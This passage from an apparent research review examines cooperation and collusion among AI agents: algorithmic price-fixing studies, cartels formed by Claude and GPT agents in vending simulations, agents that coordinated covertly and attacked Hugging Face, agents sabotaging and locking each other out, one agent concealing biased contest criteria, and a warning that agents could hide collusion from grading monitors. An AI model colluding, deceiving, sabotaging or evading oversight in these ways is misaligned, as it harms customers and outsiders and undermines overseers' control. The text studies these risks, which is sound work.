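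In his later thesis, Baumann tried the planner on Coins, the game in which agents can take coins of the other's colour. Even with direct access to the learners' value estimates, the planner needed more than 100,000 games to have an effect, and none of the five training runs reached full cooperation. In one run, a player ended up worse off than if both had taken every coin they could. Baumann suspects that the planner rewarded agents for picking up coins of any colour instead of only their own.

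Most of the CoopEval contracts only had to cover games with two labelled actions, where it is easy to choose what to pay for. In their more complex games, Christoffersen and colleagues made that choice for the agents by writing the contracts' terms by hand, such as a payment for each piece of rubbish removed from a river. The agents settled only the price. Christoffersen and colleagues say the next step is to learn the terms automatically.

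## The view that cooperation among AI agents can harm everyone else

The contracts and mediators of the previous section raise the players' total payoff, but they may harm people outside the game. Some researchers therefore think that agents that cooperate well could do more harm than agents that defect. Overfishing a lake hurts the boat owners themselves, so they have a reason to look for a remedy. But a price-fixing cartel makes money for its members, so they have no reason to end it, and their customers may not notice it.

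### How a cartel solves the sellers' dilemma

In 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, ran a simulated vending business in which three models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. According to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

Suppose for simplicity that there are two sellers and 100 customers, each of whom buys one drink from the cheaper seller. At equal prices, the sellers get 50 customers each. Their profits are:

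| | B charges $2.15 | B charges $2.14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A charges $2.15 | A gets $32.50, B gets $32.50 | A gets $0, B gets $64 |
| A charges $2.14 | A gets $64, B gets $0 | A gets $32, B gets $32 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The same reasoning applies at $2.14 and at every price down to $1.52, where cutting another cent gains a seller nothing. At that price each seller earns $1 instead of $32.50. Customers pay a total of $152 instead of $215, and the $63 they save is what the sellers lose. In a real market some people would go without a drink at the higher price, so a cartel usually costs customers more than it earns the sellers.

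Repetition can sustain the high price, just as it supports cooperation elsewhere. Suppose B responds to A's price cut with a price war at $1.52. Compared with keeping the high price, A earns $31.50 more on the day of the cut and $31.50 less on each day of the price war. Two days of punishment are enough to deter A if it values each day's profit at least 62 percent as much as the previous day's.

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that are sustained by rewards and punishments like these. Prices can also be high by mistake. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) recounts how two Amazon booksellers used pricing programs that tracked each other in 2011, which drove the price of a biology textbook to $23,698,655.93. A firm would soon fix a program that made this mistake, but it wouldn't have the same reason to fix one that colludes profitably.

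### Pricing programs that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple Q-learning agents would find a punishment scheme without being told to collude. Two sellers simultaneously chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level. Each agent remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so it had to learn 3,375 reward estimates, one for each price in each of 225 possible situations. The products differed somewhat, so a seller with a higher price kept some of its customers, and even competitive prices were about 47 percent above cost. The agents could not communicate and knew nothing about the market. They chose prices at random at first and experimented less and less as training went on.

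The researchers measured the result by the profit gain

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π is the average profit per seller, πᴺ is the profit in the equilibrium of a single round, and πᴹ is the profit when the sellers set prices as a monopolist would. The gain is 0 under full competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. Over 1,000 sessions in the main setting it averaged 0.85. It was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Early laboratory experiments with people found collusion often with two sellers and almost never with four or more, although some later ones found groups of three or four people that did about as well as the programs.

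To see what kept the prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained agent to cut its price for a single round. The other agent responded by cutting its own price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and in most cases both were back at their old prices after five to seven rounds. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

The agents never learned grim trigger, the strategy of punishing forever. They experimented so often during training that one of them would eventually have cut its price at random, and under grim trigger that would have locked both into low prices. They learned to forgive price cuts because doing so was more profitable.

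Two further tests suggest that the agents were colluding rather than failing to learn. Agents without memory, which cannot punish, made little more extra profit than the coarse price grid alone would produce. Agents that gave the next round only 35 percent as much weight as the current one had a profit gain of 0.16, and the grid could account for as much as 0.12 of that.

These agents colluded even though they were naive learners, like the agents described earlier that drifted into mutual defection. One likely reason is that they experimented a lot. In the main setting, random choices alone led an agent to try each price in each situation about 20 times, which gave it a chance to learn how its rival reacts. The temptation to defect was also slightly weaker than in the prisoner's dilemma used here. Grim trigger could sustain the monopoly price if the next round had at least about 40 percent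 of the weight of the current one, compared with 50 percent in the prisoner's dilemma. Starting estimates mattered too. When Calvano and colleagues set them very high and turned off random exploration, the agents colluded almost perfectly, which fits the later proof by Bertrand and colleagues that optimistic Q-learners can reach cooperation.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence so far comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred around 2017. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the researchers based their estimates on whether the brand's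 headquarters had adopted it, a decision that should depend less on conditions at any single station.

Adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors, and in markets of two or three stations only if all of them adopted. In an earlier working paper, Assad and the same co-authors estimated the increase at 9 percent for stations with competitors and 28 percent in two-station markets where both had adopted. The margin is only part of the price at the pump, so the price drivers paid rose by a much smaller percentage.

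If the software had simply predicted demand better, a station with no competitors should have gained too, and it should not have mattered what the station across the road was using. The pattern fits programs that respond to each other, but it doesn't show how they respond, because Assad and colleagues observed prices and not the software.

### Sellers that run on language models

A firm would have to train a Q-learning agent for a long time, but a language model can start setting prices right away. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed two GPT-4 agents in a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues used. In each of 300 rounds, each agent saw its own recent sales and profits and both sellers' recent prices, wrote plans and insights for its next turn, and set a price. The instructions told each agent to maximise long-run profit,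 but didn't mention collusion, retaliation, or that its competitor was a program.

The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs for each. The first repeated an instruction not to do anything to undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky experiments and included a reminder that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher ones, and total profits were close to what a monopolist would earn. A shopkeeper could write either prompt without intending to fix prices. Asking the model beforehand whether it would collude wouldn't help much, since GPT-4 answered the researchers that it would not lead a merchant into collusion.

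Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, only 239 mention a price war, and 221 of those are closer to avoiding one than to starting one. Agents with the first prompt wrote about 60 percent of these 221. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds, replaced the plan in an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars and deleted its insights. The agents then set prices higher than in the original runs, by about 5 percent of a monopolist's markup. Inserting sentences about undercutting in the same rounds lowered prices by about the same amount. The notes therefore influence prices, but each of these effects is small.

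The agents also reacted to each other's prices. With the first prompt, an agent cut its price by about one cent in the round after its competitor cut by 10 cents. With the second prompt, it cut by about a fifth of a cent. Fish and colleagues see this as consistent with reward and punishment, but the retaliation was far milder than Calvano and colleagues found and would hardly deter a determined undercutter. The agents may have kept prices high mainly because they had written warnings about price wars in their plans, whether or not the other agent would really have started one.

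In runs that paired the two prompts, both agents charged more than the competitive price, but the one with the undercutting prompt earned more than its rival. A firm therefore has some reason to want its agent to be the less cooperative one, as in any social dilemma. The main results also held when demand changed randomly, when products differed in quality and, in early 2026, when the agents used the much more capable GPT-5.2.

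Sellers can also collude by avoiding direct competition. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes 2024 experiments in which firms run by language models chose how much of several goods to produce. They divided the market and specialised without exchanging messages. The paper also raises a newer concern about customers who use an AI agent to shop. Platforms and sellers can separately learn complementary strategies that exploit the agent's biases, harming the customer without any agreement between them.

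Sellers that can talk to each other collude sooner. Anthropic's August 2026 post on multiagent systems describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on explicit price floors by round 3. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market.

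Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny using a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too. Unlike the explicit price floors, though, matching prices are weak evidence of collusion on their own, because sellers in fierce competition also end up charging the same price. The better test is how far the price is above the competitive level.

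Anthropic attributes the collusion to conformity among copies of a model, the same tendency that jammed its job queues. But conformity does not reliably produce cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which ruined their scores.

Collusion without an agreement also makes it hard to say who is responsible. Baronchelli points out that each owner authorises an agent's individual bargains, but nobody authorises the price level that results from thousands of them. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so this lack of clear responsibility matters for the later question of who should enforce rules between agents.

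### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of Andon Labs' vending simulation, agents manage rival machines at the same location and try to end up with the most money. They can write to each other, unlike the sellers in the study by Fish and colleagues. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used these messages to form a cartel and fix prices.

Anthropic's training of Opus 4.7 included a component on business skills and on robustness against agents that try to cheat or exploit the model. Anthropic left this component out of Opus 4.8 after finding that it had contributed to misbehaviour, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*. Anderson says in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that the cartels, lies, threats and refused refunds seen in the Arena then disappeared.

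Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and that it made less money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where it acts as an agent, for example against malicious instructions planted in the material it reads. Leaving out the training against adversarial agents could explain some of this, but other things presumably changed between the two models too.

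Cartels soon came back. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes matches between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in which only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. It formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

Claude Opus 5 later set a Vending-Bench record while inventing supplier bids, ignoring refunds and breaking truces, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). The broken truces and Sol's $2.14 drinks suggest these agents cooperate with competitors only while it is profitable. This gives customers some protection, but not much if the agents get better at spotting and punishing price cuts.

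### The break-in at Hugging Face

Agents can also collude for purposes other than setting prices. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant the agents to work independently, but they found a way to exchange messages and began to call themselves a swarm. According to Anderson, some agents reasoned that they should continue because others were already taking part, and what they learned from each other may have enabled an attack that they could not have managed alone. However, an agent was unlikely to find the messages unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the example of others may have reinforced misconduct more than it caused it. All the agents belonged to OpenAI, so there was no dilemma between rival principals, but the harm fell on an outsider, as it does with a cartel.

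### How much carries over to real markets

Sceptics can point first to how slowly the agents learn. At typical settings, the agents that Calvano and colleagues trained took about 850,000 rounds to settle into stable behaviour. If a shop changed its prices every five minutes, that would take about eight years. Prices rose well before the end of training, but the extra profit was modest at first.

Firms could shorten the wait by training their agents in simulation, but the agents would then have to collude with agents they hadn't trained with. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing trained agents with new trained partners. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, because each agent had learned to coordinate with one particular rival. The new pairs recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, although to a slightly lower level. Even a tenth of several hundred thousand rounds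 would take a shop a long time, but a program that trades many times a second would finish them much sooner.

Collusion is also harder when rivals enter and leave the market. When one seller did so at random, the profit gain fell below 0.60, punishments became mild, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable share of cases. Other complications mattered less than one might expect. The gain was still 0.80 when demand changed at random, and 0.70 when the changes were larger. It was 0.71 when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, although economists have long thought that unequal firms find it hard to agree on prices.

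The objection about training time is weak when applied to language models. GPT-4 agents reached high prices within 300 rounds without being trained for that market, and Anthropic's agents needed only three rounds when they had a private channel. But these markets were artificial in other ways. In the main study by Fish and colleagues, both sellers used the same model and had the same costs, which never changed. In a real market, a firm that sees a rival's price drop often can't tell whether the rival is undercutting it or has found a cheaper supplier. Punishing every price drop will start needless price wars, but rivals will profit from undercutting the firm if it never responds.

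There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. The German study covers one product in one country, had to infer which stations used the software, and concerns programs that came before today's language models. There seems to be no comparable study of language models that set prices, though Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the companies that have adopted generative AI for pricing. It is well established that selfish agents can collude in simple markets, but it is uncertain how often they will do so in complicated ones.

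### Why training for cooperation can also produce collusion

The earlier sections counted agents as successful when they reciprocated, retaliated against defectors and came close to the highest joint score. The same behavior would help sellers maintain a cartel. The problem is clearest for agents trained to maximize the sum of both players' points. If the players are competing sellers, their combined profit is highest at the monopoly price. The formula for Advantage Alignment likewise includes an action's effect on the co-player but not its effect on anyone else.

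A developer could add the customers' gains and losses to the agent's reward. The developer would then need to know whom the agent's deals affect and how much each party loses, which is hard to measure outside a simulation. A firm buying a sales agent also has little reason to ask for one that gives customers' money as much weight as the firm's.

The Hugging Face incident raises a similar problem for agents that work in teams. OpenAI believes that the way it trained its agents to work under a coordinating agent played an important role in making them defer to other agents. Readiness to take on tasks from others makes an assistant useful in a team, but it can also lead the assistant to drop its own task and join in something the group should not be doing. Anderson notes that Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, though apparently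 in a less serious way. Knowing whether Anthropic uses similar team training would help show whether such training is the cause.

Training agents to compete doesn't avoid the problem either. The component that Anthropic dropped was meant to protect its models from exploitation. Robust cooperators need that protection too, but the component contributed to behaviour that included illegal cartels. Agents that hold on to their own goals too firmly can also sabotage each other, as Anthropic found when it gave agents conflicting tasks.

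A second model could also watch for collusion and penalise it during training. Anderson expects this to fail as long as colluding earns a high reward, because agents would learn to collude less visibly or work together to hide it from the model that grades them.

The agents would also need to know when cooperation is welcome. Two delivery firms' agents should coordinate if their vans share a loading bay, but not if they are bidding for the same customer's order. The agents' payoffs can be identical in both cases, so training on those payoffs alone cannot teach them the difference.

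## Whether more capable agents cooperate more

Pricing agents collude because collusion is profitable, and more capable agents should be better at recognizing what benefits them. The same reasoning gives us reason to hope that more capable agents will avoid conflict. If two agents are heading for an outcome that is bad for both, there is another outcome that both prefer, and sufficiently capable agents should be able to agree on it.

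Economists associate this argument with Ronald Coase, and Tewolde and colleagues credit his 1960 work with the idea behind their contracts. Suppose a crawler's operator gains $10 a day by crawling a code host at full speed, and the host loses $30. If the host has the right to block the crawler, the crawler has to slow down. If it has no such right, it can pay the operator $20 a day to slow down, which leaves each of them $10 a day better off than at full speed. The crawler slows down in both cases, and the legal right only determines whether the host pays the operator.

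The argument assumes that bargaining takes little time or money and that agreements hold. AI agents should make the first assumption more realistic, because two people won't hire lawyers over $30, but two agents could settle the matter in seconds. Making agreements hold is harder, though AI agents have one advantage over people because they can show each other their code.

### Programs that read each other's code

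Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagines a single round of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program to play on its behalf. Each program can read the other's text before it chooses. One program a player could submit is this:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Suppose A and B both submit this program. Each copy finds that the two texts match and cooperates, so both players get 2 points. If A submits anything else, the texts differ and B's program defects. A then gets 1 point if its new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once. The payoffs are the same as with the mediator described earlier, but the players don't have to trust a third party. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*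 (2022) traces the idea back to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

If two programs cooperate only when their code is identical, changing a comment in one is enough to make them defect against each other, according to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Each program could instead run the other to see what it does, but then program A would run program B, which would run program A, and so on, so neither would ever finish.

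*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical proof instead. Its program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. No opponent can exploit FairBot, as long as the proof system never proves anything false. What two FairBots do is less obvious, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

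Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two FairBots will cooperate with each other. According to the theorem, a proof system can prove a statement whenever it can prove that the statement would be true if provable. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both would cooperate. By the theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and both cooperate. This works even if the two programs are written in different programming languages.

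FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would score one more point by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore built PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

Language models can't currently cooperate by reading each other's code. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and no known method can prove from them how it will act in a negotiation. Two agents that run on the same model also aren't identical programs if their instructions come from different principals. And each side needs evidence that the code it was shown is the code that will run. It would be more realistic for both principals to hand one decision to a short program that either side can check.

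Even when agents are perfectly transparent to each other, they can disagree over which outcome to choose. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself against hostile opponents. In one such outcome of the prisoner's dilemma, B always cooperates and A defects almost half the time, so A gets nearly 2.5 points and B barely more than 1. If A's program defects unless B's program plays its part in this outcome, and B's program defects unless A's plays its part in the reverse, both programs defect and each player gets 1 point.

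### Why rational parties still fight

Political scientists have studied a similar puzzle about war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that war destroys value, so two rational states should always prefer some peaceful settlement to it. In his example, two parties have to divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50 percent chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth

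0.5 · 100 − 20 = 30

dollars to each side. Any division that gives both of them more than $30 beats fighting, so the costs of the fight create a range of acceptable deals between $30 and $70. It isn't enough to say that nobody stops the parties from fighting, or that each has something to gain from victory. An explanation has to say why they miss that range.

Fearon considers private information one of the two best explanations for why rational parties fight. If each party is certain it would win, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. Rational parties with the same information would not disagree about who would win, so at least one must know something the other doesn't, such as the strength of its army. They could tell each other, but a party that expects a better deal if it looks strong has a reason to exaggerate.

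The same problem arises in ordinary sales. Suppose a seller's agent has an item that is worthless to the seller, and the buyer values it at either $10 or $4 with equal probability. Only the buyer's agent knows which. Asking just under $10 earns the seller about $5 on average, because half of the buyers accept, while asking just under $4 earns a little less than $4. The seller therefore does better with the high price, even though half the time it prevents a sale that could have benefited both sides. The seller won't believe a buyer who says the item is worth only $4, since a $10 buyer would say the same, so a more intelligent seller would still ask for the high price.

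The other main answer is that parties can't commit to a deal. To see how this leads to a fight, suppose A and B divide $100 every year for ten years, and the winner of a fight takes everything from then on. Today each has a 50 percent chance of winning, but from next year A's chance will be 90 percent.

- Fighting now is worth 0.5 · 1,000 − 20 = $480 to each side. Equal shares for ten years would be worth $500 each, so both would prefer that.
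- Next year, with $900 left, A will value a fight at 0.9 · 900 − 20 = $790. It will then accept nothing less, which leaves B at most $110.
- If B waits, it can therefore get at most $210, even if A gives it the entire first year's $100.

B fights now, although A would gladly commit to equal shares if it could. Fearon argues that this inability to commit, not the shift in power alone, makes preventive war rational. He gives less weight to the idea that some things can't be divided, because parties can pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

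### Whether better AI would remove these causes

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies this analysis to AI systems with general abilities at or above human level. Such systems might handle both problems much better than states do. They could let others inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But an early system might be able to start a destructive conflict before it could do either. Designing a more transparent successor also takes time, which a system racing against rivals may think it can't spare. So greater capability could make conflict worse at first, even if it later reduces it.

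Inspection can also reveal too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country that could avoid a war by proving that its army is strong. But inspectors would also find its weak point, which its rival could then attack. So the country keeps them out, and if its rival thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, they go to war. A firm that has to open its books to prove its costs is in a similar position.

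DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents can escape this trap if they can disclose information conditionally. Each agent submits a device that reveals its information only to agents whose devices commit them to the agreed deal and to not misusing what they learn. Every efficient outcome that leaves each party at least as well off as it would be under punishment can then be an equilibrium. DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that nobody can fake the information, and they acknowledge that current systems lack these abilities.

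Agents can also miss a deal in a way that neither transparency nor commitment fixes, and that commitment can even cause. In the $100 example, suppose each party can bind itself in advance to accept no less than $60. If neither commits, they split the money equally. If only one commits, the other gives in and takes $40, which is more than the $30 it would get by fighting. If both commit, they fight. When the chance that the other party has committed is q, committing yields 60 − 30q dollars on average and staying flexible yields 50 − 10q, so committing is better whenever q is below one half. Two agents that both estimate q at 40 percent will both commit and then fight.

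Clifton suggests fallback rules under which agents that have made incompatible commitments bargain again instead of fighting. Clifton also warns that small improvements in the ability to commit could do harm, because they would make threats as well as promises more credible.

All of this assumes that the agents dislike conflict. Training could weaken that dislike if it rewards agents for beating their opponents rather than for their own scores, because hurting a rival then benefits an agent as much as helping itself. Clifton thinks it unlikely that agents would lose nothing from conflict, but even a mild preference for harming rivals shrinks the range of deals they would accept.

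The theory therefore predicts that capable agents will stop missing deals through carelessness or poor arithmetic, but will still sometimes fail to cooperate because of hidden information, broken promises and clashing demands.

### Sharing a lake in GovSim

Early language models failed for simpler reasons. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of a model share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses. The group can safely take 50 tons a month, so each agent could catch 120 tons over 12 months. If they empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic, one to a pasture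 and the other to a polluted river.

Each model played each version five times. The resource lasted all 12 months in 53 percent of runs with GPT-4o, 47 percent with Claude 3 Opus, 40 percent with GPT-4 Turbo and 7 percent with GPT-4. Alibaba's Qwen-110B was the only openly available model with any runs that lasted 12 months, at 20 percent. Most of the weaker models used up the resource in the first month.

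This pattern fits the optimists' prediction and their reason for it, which is that taking only 10 tons also benefits a selfish agent if it looks far enough ahead and expects the others to do the same. Piatti and colleagues attributed most failures to models not working out how their catch would affect the group in the long term. A model's skill at forming beliefs about other agents correlated strongly with how long its group survived (0.83). Prompting agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did also improved survival. Letting agents talk to each other improved survival too, and reduced overuse by 21 percent.

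Cooperation among the GPT-4o agents was still easy to disturb. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four agents that had already played for three months, the survival rate fell from 53 to 33 percent. In some runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

These models are long out of date, and current ones could presumably do the arithmetic. GovSim mainly shows that this kind of cooperation requires some capability. It can't show whether agents cooperate once they all understand the game.

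### Reasoning models that contribute less

More careful thought can also lead an agent to notice that it can earn more by defecting. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested this in a single round of the four-player public goods game described earlier, except that each player could contribute either all of their 100 points or none. The prompt set no goal and described the best strategy and any future interaction as uncertain.

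GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado made it write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in 33 percent of trials, and five or six steps were enough to produce most of the drop. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect. In one of the five-step trials, GPT-4o's last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although the prompt contained no such instruction.

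They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. The numbers below are the trials out of 100 in which each model cooperated:

| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma, without reasoning | With reasoning | Public goods, without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
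| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the cleanest comparison because it is a single model whose reasoning can be turned on or off, and its cooperation fell only slightly. GPT-4o and o1 differ in training as well as in whether they reason. DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated even without reasoning, so the developer's choices seem to matter at least as much as reasoning does.

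Defecting earns the most points in a single round, so the drop could simply mean that reasoning helps models find the selfish answer. Li and Shirado also tested repeated play, in groups of four that played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. Groups of only GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 agents earned 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o began by cooperating 95 percent of the time and o1 20 percent, and the group's cooperation rate ended below 50 percent. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

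Better foresight should have prevented such low earnings, at least among four copies of o1, which would all have gained from cooperating. But o1 was never told that another round would follow, so it may have treated each round as the only one.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot, which grew by a factor of 1.6. In one of the groups, members could reward or punish each other. For each token they gave up, they could add one token to another member's total or take away three. If everyone joined that group and contributed everything, each agent would earn 52 tokens per round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed. The prompt again set no goal.

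| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less | Tokens earned per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
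| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

The first four models, which don't use extended reasoning, contributed more than any of the others. People in the experiment this design is based on contributed 18.3 tokens on average. The o1-mini agents gradually left the group that allowed rewards and punishments, and their contributions eventually fell to zero. One wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". The agents ended up earning about what everyone gets when nobody contributes, so this reasoning didn't work well even for them.

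The three o3-mini rows are one model at three reasoning settings, and it contributed more as the amount of reasoning increased. This is weak evidence against a simple rule that more reasoning means less cooperation, because the high setting had only one run, in which many agents gave almost nothing and others gave a lot. The agents at the high setting also earned the least of all, probably because they punished each other more than the other models did, and each punishment destroys four tokens in total.

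Humans in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Rewards in this game move tokens from one agent to another without destroying any, but they may deter free-riding less than punishment does.

### Larger models and newer models

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested a much larger set of 41 openly available models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, in six games with two groups of five players. They placed each model's play on a scale from 0, the best outcome for the group, to 1, the selfish equilibrium. Each tenfold increase in size moved play about 0.05 or 0.06 towards the group's best outcome.

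Reasoning versions of models did not play clearly differently from other versions, and neither a model's mathematical skill nor a prompt to think step by step had a clear effect. A prompt to consider what the other players were thinking moved play towards the group's best outcome by 0.035. These results don't fit the claim that reasoning makes models selfish, although the confidence interval for reasoning versions is wide enough to allow an effect in either direction.

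The effect of size is also an average over very different games. In the easiest one, everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, and full effort by everyone is an equilibrium. Models came close to the group's best outcome in 64 percent of cases in that game, compared with 2.4 percent in a public goods game and 0.5 percent in a game about a shared resource. Larger models may have improved mostly at games like the first, where players need to coordinate but have no incentive to free-ride.

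The gap between reasoning and other models may also have been temporary. Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models defect in single rounds with or without reasoning, so recent models no longer reliably cooperate when they answer directly. Developers may have trained their ordinary models to behave like reasoning models, though outsiders can't easily check this.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

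The experiment closest to a test with real work is one Anthropic described in August 2026, modelled on behaviour it had seen in actual use. Anthropic told three copies of one Claude model to each move the same Python software to a different programming language. It didn't tell them about each other or about the conflicting instructions. It did 120 four-hour runs per model.

The agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work. With every model tested, they quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work while protecting their own. Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

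- by force, when one agent shut the others out
- by passivity, when all but one gave up and refused to escalate
- by truce, when all three agreed to stand down or on some other solution
- not at all

Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs (about 118 of 120). In some of these runs, one agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done.

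Fearon's causes of war are easy to recognise here. At first, each agent didn't know that the others were also following instructions, and it mistook their work for hostility. None of them had a reason to hide this, so they could end the conflict by sharing it. In the successful runs, the agents wrote messages explaining their tasks, apologised, removed the harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

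The software was also hard to divide because the final version could use only one language. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers accepted the result. The agent working in Rust chose criteria that looked neutral but would probably favour Rust, and noted privately that it should not appear to be picking criteria to suit itself. By accepting the result, the losers gave up the tasks their users had assigned. That may be fine inside one company, but a firm would probably complain if its agent conceded a contract to a rival this way.

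One of Anthropic's most capable models almost always reached the deal, which gives some reason for optimism. Anthropic is more cautious, because its Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce. It concludes that a model's skill at carrying out tasks is separate from its inclination to cooperate, and that a more capable model can take forceful action faster. In a live system, an hour of forceful action could do a lot of damage even if a truce follows.

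The truces may also have been easier to reach than they would be between rivals. All three agents were copies of one model, so each could guess how the others would respond to an apology. They had no money at stake, and unlike the agents of two competing firms, they had a human with authority over all of them who could sort out the instructions.

Anthropic's other tests measured how well its models handle information that only some agents have. In one, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At higher rates, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 percent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 percent. In another, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and the facts that favoured the right one were scattered among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of the other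 models between 17 and 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly.

More capable agents should therefore find it harder to bluff each other, at least when they can check claims against other sources. But the buyer who says an item is worth only $4 to it still can't prove that. And the agents that held the missing facts in these tests had no reason to conceal them.

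### What would settle the question

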